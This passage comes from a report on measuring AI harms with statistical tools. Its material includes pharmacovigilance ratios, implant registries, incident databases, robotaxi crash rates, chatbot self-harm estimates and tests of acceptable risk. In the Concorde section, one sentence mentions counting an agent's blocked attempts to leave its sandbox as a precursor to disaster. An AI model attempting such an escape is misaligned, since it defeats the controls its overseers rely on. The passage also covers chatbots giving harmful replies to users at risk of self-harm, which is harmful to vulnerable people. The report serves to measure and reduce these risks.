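| Lawsuits over another drug bring in 6,000 more reports of liver failure | 0.8 |

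In the last row, the lawsuits raise liver failure's share of reports about all other drugs from 1% to 3.9%. This hides the problem with drug X, an effect regulators call masking.

Lawsuits have produced some extreme reporting odds ratios. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* looked for drugs linked to the death of bone tissue. For tenofovir disoproxil, an antiviral drug, the ratio was 158 across all reports but 6.3 in reports from health professionals. Lawyers submitted 84.5% of the 7,027 cases, and health professionals submitted only 148. The lower ratio is still well above 1, so the large share of reports from lawyers doesn't show that the drug is harmless.

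Removing reports labelled as coming from lawyers is not enough to correct for this, because many people whom lawyers encourage to report do so as ordinary consumers. In the same study, 46 of 47 suspicious drugs still counted as suspicious after the researchers excluded those reports, but only 35 did when they kept only health professionals' reports.

Relying on reports from professionals to exclude those prompted by lawsuits can also hide harms that matter greatly to patients. In *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia*, professionals supplied only about a third of the reports of hair loss, perhaps because doctors treating cancer concentrate on side effects that could kill.

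Reports about chatbots and suicide are likely to have the same problems. These deaths attract wide coverage, and several families have sued. When reports rise, an analyst should check whether cases from sources other than news stories and court filings have risen too.

### How implant registries supply the denominator

The FDA also collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. The agency warns that these reports alone can't establish how often a problem occurs, whether the rate is changing or how one device compares with another. Suppose one hip implant has 500 reports and another has 1,000. If surgeons have fitted 5,000 of the first and 50,000 of the second, the first has five times as many reports per implant.

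Several countries solve this problem with an implant registry. Surgeons record each implant when they fit it, and the registry links that record to any later operation to replace the implant, known as a revision. The registry shows how many people have each model, how long they have had it and how many needed a revision.

Registry data exposed problems with the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales showed that about 12% of patients with one version and 13% with the other needed revision surgery within five years. Both rates already exceeded the ten-year benchmark of 10% set by NICE, which advises the health service there. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide that August, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000.

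A revision rate is still an imperfect measure of harm because it leaves out patients who live with the pain or are too frail for surgery. Publicity can also raise the rate, since a recall leads more patients to have scans and some to have operations they would otherwise have put off.

A hospital could keep a similar registry for diagnostic software by recording which version a doctor used on each patient and what happened afterwards. A registry would be much harder to keep for a general chatbot because people switch between products, companies replace the models behind them, and no event marks a product's failure as clearly as a second operation does.

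### What AI incident databases capture and miss

Most AI products have no registry like these, so outsiders rely on databases built mainly from news reports. When Mengesha and colleagues counted the incidents in the two best-known databases in 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to an incident.

Much of the gap comes from how they collect stories. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them. It looks for related articles within a four-day window, so a death in March, the lawsuit over it in June and the trial the next year could count as three incidents. It also includes general articles about a type of harm.

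The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit stories and on editors to separate individual incidents from general coverage. Its 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the 5,866 submissions, mostly after coming across an article. The yearly count therefore depends partly on how much time a small group of people has.

Both databases are best at capturing sudden, dramatic harms, such as a driverless car killing a pedestrian, when the people harmed speak English and can attract attention. They are likely to miss slow or scattered harms, such as Mengesha and colleagues' example of a credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can see the pattern, and the lender may replace the system before anyone identifies the problem.

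Fraud shows how large the gap between recorded incidents and actual cases can be. For 2025, the researchers found 21 entries in the AI Incident Database about Americans losing money to investment scams that used deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. The FBI received about 4,400 complaints that year of investment fraud that mentioned AI. Even those complaints probably came from a small minority of victims, since older surveys suggest that about 5% of people cheated in mass-market frauds complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. Some database entries also cover many victims, and the language model's estimate of the total harmed in the 21 entries ranged from 23 to 970,166.

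An analyst could apply the PRR to these databases because it doesn't require user numbers, but the result would depend heavily on the comparison group. Suppose 12 of a chatbot's 60 incidents involve self-harm, compared with 40 of the 1,400 incidents involving all other AI systems. The PRR is 7. But those other systems include driverless cars and face recognition, which can't encourage anyone to self-harm. If other chatbots account for 400 of the 1,400 incidents and all 40 self-harm cases, the PRR relative to other chatbots is only 2.

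### News reports against mandatory crash reports

Abraham and colleagues tested how well news-based counts follow a more complete record. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision within ten days. The researchers compared these reports with driverless-car entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

The two monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.20. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, while California had at least one collision in every month.

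The researchers also wanted to know whether they could tell from the news reports which phase a harm had reached. They borrowed the idea of phases from public health agencies, which often have to act on patchy data during an epidemic. The six phases are no known cases, rare cases, rapid expansion, a persistently high rate without effective controls, a persistent rate that controls are reducing, and rare cases under control.

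When they classified each month separately from the two sources, the phases matched 15.3% of the time. Chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.06

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so the news reports were almost useless for this purpose. The exact figures may be wrong, because the paper counts 85 months in a 74-month period.

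The comparison is a little unfair because the database isn't meant to include every minor collision. A good archive of serious crashes could still have a low correlation with a count made up mostly of minor ones. The result shows that news reports can't replace collision counts, but it doesn't show how many serious crashes are missing from the news.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that fleet growth was driving the count. That is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also consistent with no change in the rate.

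The researchers conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the database alongside what they know about the industry. As an example, the researchers read the incident reports and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident there in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This is a weak test, because they already knew the industry's history. All three events also concern how many cars were on the road, not how safely they drove.

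Deepfake risk is even harder to estimate, because no mandatory record exists to check against and nobody knows how many people make deepfakes. The researchers estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had "starred", or bookmarked, eight deepfake programs. After adjusting for this and for public interest, they found that risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. But stars mostly reflect interest among programmers. If a million people started making deepfakes through a simple website, the denominator might not change, and the estimated risk would rise even if each user were no more likely to cause harm.

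### Mengesha and colleagues' verdict on self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately, then put each problem into one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Under the framework, a problem is unclassifiable if the evidence is too weak. Deepfake investment scams fall into this category, as do wrongful arrests based on face recognition, because nobody publishes how many face recognition searches state and local police make. Leaving these problems unclassified is a strength of the framework, since readers could have mistaken a guess for a finding.

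On their estimates for chatbots and self-harm, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million between 2024 and 2025, and relevant ones from 4 million to 12 million. The change in harm per exposure is therefore:

(4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) = 1.67 ÷ 3 = 0.56

The paper prints this division as 3 ÷ 1.7 instead of 1.7 ÷ 3, but its answer, 0.55, is nearly right. Because the rate fell while exposure rose, the verdict is "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

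The 58.6% is smaller than the share of simulations in which the rate fell. The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. With those margins, their formulas imply that the rate falls in about 82% of simulations, rises in about 14%, and changes too little to count either way in the rest. The researchers then subtract the 14% from the 82%, which leaves about 69%, and treat everything else as unclassifiable. Dividing the 69% in the ratio 82 to 14 gives roughly 59% for "mitigating" and 10% for "escalating".

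The simulation can't test the assumptions behind the estimates. The most important assumption is that the failure shares from OpenAI's hard test conversations apply to ordinary use, because dividing estimated harm by exposure just produces those same shares.

If the tests exaggerated failures equally in both years, the rate would still have fallen to 0.56 of its former level. The verdict would be doubtful only if the tests exaggerated the improvement, and some evidence suggests they do. In the researchers' tests, the share of failures fell from 60% for the older GPT-4o to 8% for the October 2025 version of GPT-5, a drop of 87%. OpenAI's clinicians compared the same two models on hard conversations and found a drop of only 52%.

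The table shows how much this matters. The shares of conversations are rough because user numbers were interpolated for the months between the researchers' estimates. The last column sets GPT-4o's failure rate at 100 and assumes that the August version of GPT-5 was no better.

| Part of 2025 | Share of the year's relevant conversations | Failure share the researchers used | Failure rate using the clinicians' result (2024 = 100) |
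|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 44% | 60% | 100 |
| August and September | 20% | 20% | 100 |
| October to December | 36% | 8% | 48 |
| Whole year | 100% | 33% | 81 |

Harm per exposure would have fallen by 19% instead of 44% if we use the clinicians' result. With that smaller fall, the same formulas give "unclassifiable" a weight of about 72% and "mitigating" only 18%. The rate probably fell, since OpenAI's estimates for live traffic also improved, but the size of the fall is too uncertain to label the whole year confidently.

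The size of the later improvement also depends on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that failures on two other sets of difficult self-harm prompts fell by 47% and 44% between the August and October versions, while the researchers' figures imply a fall of 60%.

Their other main assumption is that the weekly share of users showing signs of suicidal planning or intent was the same on every platform for two years. OpenAI put this share at 0.15% for ChatGPT in October 2025. A constant error would not affect the failure rate, but a change in the share over time could reverse the finding that total harm grew. If the true share was 0.25% in 2024 and fell to 0.15% in 2025 as more people began using chatbots for everyday tasks, both years would have had 4 million harmful conversations.

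Applying OpenAI's scores to other companies also overstates the improvement. ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. If rivals handled 35% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and had not improved, the average failure share that year would have been about 42%, not 33%. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and are popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and products like this one separately, which seems wise because most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers.

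### Incidents growing more slowly than usage

In the July 2026 insurance report, Trout and colleagues examined whether advanced AI is becoming more reliable per use. They wanted an equivalent of deaths per mile driven. Since no such figure exists, they combined several measures of incidents into one index and several measures of usage into another, setting each to 1 in 2023.

| Index | What it combines | Level in 2025 |
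|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic | 3.8 |
| Usage | ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, text processed by AI models, and business spending on AI models | 19.3 |

The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell by about 80% in two years (3.8 ÷ 19.3 = 0.20). To check that no single source was responsible for the drop, the researchers recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two sources each time. The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 recalculations.

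This check can't detect a bias that affects several sources at once. News outlets have limited space, and a chatbot's mistake becomes less newsworthy once people are used to such mistakes. If the true harm rate had stayed the same while the share of incidents reaching the index fell from 10% to 2%, the ratio would also have dropped by 80%. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting lowers the database's counts more than greater media attention raises them.

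Trout and his colleagues list other weaknesses. They have only three yearly data points, and some sources have no figures for 2023. The incident index mixes actual harms with accusations and with harms that a company prevented, such as when Anthropic bans an account. Newer "reasoning" models inflate the usage index because they process far more text to answer the same question, without giving people any more help. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in how risky the technology looks, although he and his colleagues are open about these limits.

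Their most useful comparison takes both numbers from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's enforcement figures, which include content it removed and material it reported to child-protection authorities, grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so enforcement per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have raised the enforcement figures, so the true improvement could be larger. But this is much weaker evidence that AI became safer per use than the 80% fall is.

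## Checking small counts and differences between groups

Some claims about AI safety depend on a handful of events, and others on finding none at all. A reviewer who reads 600 conversations without finding a harmful reply has not shown that the chatbot never gives one. The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

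If none of n conversations contains a harmful reply, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, or 0.5% for 600 conversations. If each conversation independently has a chance p of a harmful reply, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p × n ≈ −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, when p is small.

To show that a chatbot's rate is below one in a million, a company needs to review about 3 million conversations and find no events. Each event it finds raises the number it needs to review.

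| Harmful replies found | Conversations needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million |

These numbers assume a random sample and a review that catches every harmful reply. If the review caught only 60%, the company would have to find none in 5 million conversations. It would need still more conversations if harmful replies cluster among a few users. At two minutes each, reading 3 million conversations would take 100,000 hours, so software would have to do most of the reading.

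The same rule shows why a "100% reduction" can mean very little. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta or Los Angeles. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give an upper limit of 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles give an upper limit of 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

### How many miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate was no higher, the fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

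miles = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the distance needed. That distance depends on the confidence required. At 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, it falls to about 64 million miles.

Any real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was 20% safer than human drivers. It would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone.

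Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost exactly the RAND distance, but its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) counted two in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) describes one of them, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park and was thrown into the path of another car.

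Waymo's two crashes in 127 million miles work out to 1.6 per 100 million. A researcher Zipper interviewed pointed out that this is worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 37% below the average instead of 26% above it.

The comparison also mixes units, since the national figure counts deaths and Waymo's counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes. If fatal crashes involve 1.5 vehicles on average, the comparable human rate is about 1.9, which is higher than Waymo's.

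### Putting an interval around a small count

A Poisson interval shows how far a count of independent events could be from its expected number by chance. The lower end is the expected number at which a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the expected number at which a count this low or lower would be equally rare.

| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
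|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

(The upper limit for zero is 3.7 rather than 3 because this interval allows 2.5% at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top.)

Dividing the interval for Waymo's two fatal crashes by 127 million miles gives a rate of 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. The true rate could be anywhere from 85% below the national average to more than four times that average. A fleet with exactly the average rate would have two or more fatal crashes over the same distance 47% of the time.

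Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes for its 271.3 million miles. Even if there were no more after the first two, the interval would be 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which still includes the national average. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a death in August 2026, when an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 miles an hour. That death shouldn't be counted with the 271.3 million miles, which run only through June and exclude Dallas.

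How long it takes to get an answer depends on how much safer the cars are. If Waymo's rate of fatal crashes were 80% below the RAND benchmark, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that its rate is lower. Over that distance, a fleet at the benchmark rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes only 5% of the time, while Waymo would have two or fewer 87% of the time. At its average pace in the first half of 2026, about 17 million miles a month, Waymo would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027. Zipper cites Koopman's estimate that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

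Both estimates assume that miles driven on older software are still relevant. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, since an update could make the cars much more dangerous. Waymo pools its software versions because splitting the miles would leave too few for a reliable comparison. A city judging the fleet's record so far can reasonably pool them, but a regulator approving new software can't assume that the old record applies. The problem is worse for chatbots, because developers may replace a model before anyone has reviewed 3 million of its conversations.

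### Concorde before and after July 2000

The supersonic airliner Concorde carried passengers from 1976 without a fatal accident until 25 July 2000, when an Air France flight crashed just after leaving Paris and killed 113 people. The fleet had made roughly 80,000 flights by then.

| | Fatal accidents | Rate per million flights | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 0 | 0 | 0 to 46 |
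| After the crash | 1 | 12.5 | 0.3 to 70 |

Other jets had very roughly one fatal accident per million flights, so the crash took Concorde from a perfect record to a rate about 12 times theirs. But the intervals before and after the crash overlap almost completely. An airliner with the ordinary rate would have a clean record after 80,000 flights 92% of the time, so Concorde's clean record was not good evidence that it was unusually safe. The crash was better evidence of danger, but still weak, because an ordinary airliner would have at least one fatal accident in that many flights about 8% of the time.

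Concorde's less serious failures were more informative than the crash because there were more of them. A burst tyre led to the crash, and French investigators counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, six of which had punctured a fuel tank. An AI company can similarly count failures that might lead to a rare disaster, such as an agent's blocked attempts to leave its sandbox. These counts are useful only if the lesser failures do lead to the disaster.

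### Groups that an average hides

Even a precisely measured average can differ from the rate for almost every user. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users come to harm at a rate of 500 per 100,000 a year and everyone else at 5 per 100,000. The average is about 10 per 100,000, and about half of the harm falls on the 1%.

A large study can miss serious harm in such a group. Roughly one person in 250 has an ongoing psychotic illness, so a random sample of 10,000 users would include about 40 of them. If nobody in the sample came to serious harm, the rule of three would put the overall rate below 0.03%, but the rate among those 40 could be as high as 7.5%. Trials often exclude such people, as the Therabot trial did.

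The data from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to count three groups separately, but they don't supply the harm rates.

| Group | Reason to count it separately | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 5.1% of Americans aged 12 to 17 made a suicide plan in 2025, compared with 1.8% of adults | How often chatbots reply harmfully to minors |
| Heavy users | A small group accounts for most emotionally charged conversations with ChatGPT | How many of them come to harm, and whether heavy use came first |
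| People with earlier illness | Vanderbilt's raters mostly judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms | How many people with the same illnesses use chatbots without harm |

OpenAI's 2025 estimates of users in distress don't separate minors from adults. At the survey rates, if a tenth of a chatbot's users were aged 12 to 17, about 2.1% of all its users would make a suicide plan in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If half were that age, about 3.5% would. A product popular with teenagers could therefore look much worse than a rival purely because its users are younger.

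The counts for people who are already ill are too small for precise comparisons. The Danish records had 20 cases of delusions per 100,000 psychiatric patients, and the Vanderbilt records had 13 cases of psychosis per 100,000. The Poisson intervals for these rates are 10 to 36 and 9 to 19, so chance alone could explain the difference, even before allowing for the different definitions and periods.

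### When the overall rate falls and every group gets worse

A change in who uses a product can reverse a trend. In this invented example, a chatbot begins with many teenage users and then becomes popular with adults.

| | Year 1 users | Year 1 harms | Year 1 rate per 100,000 | Year 2 users | Year 2 harms | Year 2 rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 400,000 | 200 | 50 | 400,000 | 240 | 60 |
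| Adults | 600,000 | 60 | 10 | 3,600,000 | 432 | 12 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 260 | 26 | 4,000,000 | 672 | 16.8 |

The overall rate falls by 35% even though it rises by 20% among both minors and adults. Minors made up 40% of users in the first year and only 10% in the second, so the second year's average gives more weight to adults, whose rate is lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

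The usual correction is to apply the new rates to the old mix of users. Here that gives (0.4 × 60) + (0.6 × 12) = 31.2 per 100,000, which is 20% higher than the first year's 26. Sharma and colleagues checked for a trend within each topic of conversation for the same purpose.

The correction works only for characteristics the company records accurately. If many minors claim to be adults, their harms will raise the adult rate and make the gap between the groups look smaller. A company also cannot easily adjust for an illness that users never mention.

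### Checking many harms every week

Splitting the data by group helps an analyst find hidden harm, but it leads to more false alarms. Suppose a team tracks 20 kinds of harm and tests each week's counts with a method that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If nothing has changed, the team should expect one false alarm a week, or 52 a year. Checking each harm in five groups of users would raise this to five a week.

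Testing a running total also produces false alarms. If a team tracks one harm for a year and retests all the data so far every week, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%, compared with 5% for a single test. If the team stops at the first "significant" result, it will often stop when the rate is high by chance.

Vaccine safety researchers have to look often, because waiting a year for one clean test could leave people exposed to a dangerous product. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC runs with American health-care organisations, has dealt with this by using sequential tests. Researchers choose the outcomes, the period at risk after vaccination and the length of monitoring in advance. At each look, they compare the cases so far with the number expected. One common method, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, gives the excess a score:

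score = observed × ln(observed ÷ expected) − (observed − expected)

The score is zero if there is no excess. Researchers set the alarm level high enough that the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period, not at each look, is 5%. If they plan to monitor until they would expect ten cases, the alarm level is about 3.5.

Suppose the researchers expect four cases by a certain week. Nine cases would set off an alarm in a single test at the 5% level, but they score only 2.3 in the weekly test. Ten cases score 3.2, and 11 score 4.1, which sets off the alarm. Because the researchers test every week, they need two more cases before they act on the statistics.

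This corrects for repeated looks at one outcome, but not for tracking many outcomes. A team that monitored 20 harms this way for a year would still expect about one false alarm, down from 52. It could cut this to about one every 20 years by allowing each harm a 0.25% chance of a false alarm per year, but it would then need more cases to detect a real problem, so it helps to keep the list of outcomes short.

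After an alarm, vaccine researchers check for data errors and for changes in how doctors record diagnoses. They also read the patients' records and try another comparison group. A chatbot team would also need to check whether its detector or its mix of users had changed. If the excess remains after those checks, the team can look for it in conversations that did not contribute to the alarm.

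## Deciding how a developer or regulator should respond

Even a well-established excess of harm doesn't settle whether a company should retrain its model, a regulator should withdraw the product, or a government should pay for more crisis lines, because these decisions need different measures.

### Which measure suits which decision

| Decision | Measure that suits it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
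| Did a fix to a model work? | Harm per relevant opportunity, against the last version | The fix may drive away the people at risk |
| Should a regulator permit a product? | Harm rate against a matched professional or existing service | Many users may have had access to neither |
| Which harm should a government tackle first? | Total burden | The largest harm may be the hardest to prevent |
| Does a group need protection? | That group's own rate | Small groups give uncertain rates |
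| Is a possible disaster acceptable? | An absolute limit set before release | Nobody can check the limit by counting disasters |

In 2026, OpenAI tested a feature that gives ChatGPT summaries of safety-related context. OpenAI found that safe-response performance improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. This is the right kind of measure for judging a fix because growth in the number of users doesn't affect it, but a developer or regulator also needs the absolute rate. If safe replies became 39% more common, at most 72% of replies in the self-harm tests were safe before (100 ÷ 1.39), and the share could have been much lower.

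A rate per opportunity can also improve for a bad reason. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month about self-harm and replies badly in 200 of them, or 2%. A new version gives a hotline number at the first sign of distress, and as a result many users stop confiding in it. It then has 4,000 such conversations a month and replies badly in 60, or 1.5%. The developer should find out what happened to the other 6,000 conversations before calling this a success.

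A regulator deciding whether to permit a product should look at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. Waymo passes this test on the IIHS figures, because even at that end its crash rate is 60% below the human rate. The Austin data alone, with only two crashes, could not have passed. Marginal risk is a poor basis for permission if the baseline rises with every release.

Ranking products by harm rate can lead to different priorities than ranking them by total harm. Suppose a therapy chatbot harms 1% of its 20,000 users and a general chatbot harms 0.001% of its billion users. The therapy chatbot's rate is 1,000 times as high, so its users need protection sooner. But it harms 200 people while the general chatbot harms 10,000, so a health ministry could prevent more harm by improving the general one.

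Mengesha and colleagues pair each of their four categories with a response: urgent action for "escalating" harms, targeted protection for "concentrating" ones, continued monitoring for "mitigating" ones, and perhaps no extra measures for "receding" ones. These categories are useful for spotting changes but not for setting priorities, because they don't account for how large the harm is. A harm that rises from one case to two could count as "escalating", while one that falls from a million cases to 900,000 could count as "receding".

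To protect particular groups, Santoro wants health-care rates split by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Safeguards for teenagers likewise need to be judged with figures specific to teenagers. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a failure of these safeguards and OpenAI's first report on teen use. To judge the alerts, a regulator would need to know how many teenagers should have triggered one and how many of their parents received it, rather than the share of all ChatGPT users who are in distress.

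Some harms are so grave that a single case calls for a response. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a developer that waits to measure a rate may act too late. The World Health Organization's rules treat smallpox this way, requiring countries to report even one case. An AI developer can similarly decide before release which events will make it stop a model immediately.

### Low rates and large numbers

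When OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, critics multiplied the percentage by the number of users. Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at UCSF, said that with hundreds of millions of users it "actually can be quite a few people", according to MyJoyOnline. At 800 million users, it comes to 560,000 a week. (MyJoyOnline and Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) both say that the 0.07% includes suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI counted separately.)

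OpenAI's announcement said that distress is "universally present in human societies", so a growing user base will include some of it. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have users with every kind of human trouble, and tens of thousands of them would be expected to die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. The company also told the BBC that the small percentage amounts to a meaningful number of people.

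Nagata and OpenAI can therefore both be right, since Nagata was describing how many people may need help, while OpenAI was disputing whether their distress is evidence against the product. The figure of 560,000 people is not an estimate of harm caused by ChatGPT, but how ChatGPT responds to them still matters. Nagata also said that AI can broaden access to mental health support.

The main disagreement is over what a company owes people whose troubles it didn't cause. A general chatbot writes half of the conversation, so it is unconvincing to excuse its developer by comparing it to a telephone network, which nobody blames for the conversations it carries. Companies with a much smaller role can also prevent harm cheaply. Britain limited the size of paracetamol packs in 1998, although the manufacturers hadn't caused anyone's suicidal thoughts. Hawton and colleagues (2013) estimated that deaths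 from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales were 43% lower over the next 11 years than expected from the earlier trend.

Totals can mislead when people use them to rank companies. If ten companies with 80 million users each replaced ChatGPT and the rate stayed the same, each would have 56,000 users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Each company's total would be a tenth of ChatGPT's, but just as many people would need help overall. A regulator comparing companies therefore needs rates for similar users. Totals are still useful for planning services and deciding where safeguards could help the most people.

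### What preventability and cost add

A large burden isn't automatically the best place to start, because a remedy may prevent very little of it. An analyst can compare remedies with two calculations:

harms prevented = people harmed × share the remedy would prevent

cost per harm prevented = cost of the remedy ÷ harms prevented

| Invented yearly figures | Wrong advice about common medicines | Encouragement of dangerous fasting |
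|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share the remedy would prevent | 2% | 60% |
| Harms prevented | 200 | 600 |
| Cost of the remedy | $40 million | $6 million |
| Cost per harm prevented | $200,000 | $10,000 |

If the harms are equally serious, the company should start with fasting, even though medicine advice harms ten times as many people. It should then keep looking for a better remedy for the larger problem.

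Companies have to measure how much harm a remedy prevents, because plausible remedies can fail. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted by MyJoyOnline, says that someone mentally at risk may be unable to heed a warning. Human review can also come too late to help. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

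The downsides of a remedy include its effects on people who didn't need it. Among a billion users, a detector with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about a million. These false alarms may do little harm if a flag only makes the chatbot more careful, but they could do more harm than the detector prevents if a flag leads to locked accounts or calls to the police. When OpenAI added the safety summaries, it tested for one such downside and found that the quality of everyday conversations stayed broadly the same.

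### Tests of acceptable risk in other fields

Other industries have three main ways of deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

| Test | Numerical standard | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | In Britain, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for the public is normally intolerable | Somebody must price the remedy and the harm |
| At least as good as the existing system | None, since the existing system's rate is the standard | A new kind of harm may have no existing system |
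| Fixed limit | For airliners, 1 in a billion per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure | Nobody can show by testing that an AI model meets such a limit |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets out the first test in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Below the upper limit, a company must still reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Below about one in a million a year, regulators don't usually demand further measures. Suppose a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million and counts a cost of more than three times that, or $30 million, as grossly disproportionate. A safeguard that prevents ten deaths for $200 million, or $20 million each, would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would still have to adopt it.

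The British limits were designed for people exposed to workplaces and industrial sites, not for products with a billion users. Among a billion people, a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would mean 100,000 deaths a year, more than the number of suicides expected among them at the world's average rate. Even a risk of one in a million would mean 1,000 deaths a year. The rule to keep reducing the risk would therefore be more useful for chatbots than the numerical limits.

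French railways use the second test, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The test suits robotaxis because regulators can compare them with human drivers. Since only overall safety has to match, a system can be worse in some respects if it is better in others. A city might accept this trade-off between types of crash, but should be reluctant to accept more cyclist deaths in exchange for fewer motorist deaths.

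Regulators based the airliner limit on a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these accidents involved failures of the aircraft's systems, or about 1 per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that a plane has about 100 possible types of catastrophic failure and divided the allowance among them, which gave each type a limit of 1 per billion hours. Under the rule of three, showing that a plane meets this limit by flying alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components and the number of backups. They can't yet do the same for an AI model, because its errors don't come from parts with known failure rates and two copies of a model may make the same mistake.

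German railways have applied a fixed yearly limit called minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the death rate of the healthiest age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows a new technology to add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000. With a billion users, this limit would allow 10,000 extra deaths a year, so a widely used product also needs a limit on total deaths.

### A rise in the rate as the trigger

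Article 88 of the EU's medical-device regulation (2017) requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents or expected side effects, compared with what the manufacturer said was foreseeable. The duty applies if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and has created, or may create, an unacceptable danger. Manufacturers report serious incidents one by one under Article 87. For Article 88, they must choose their statistical method and observation period in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable test after seeing the data.

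A trigger based on statistical significance would suit harms such as bad advice or growing dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produce a single incident that anyone would report. But significance alone would be a poor trigger for products of very different sizes.

| Incidents expected in a month | Incidents observed | Increase | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
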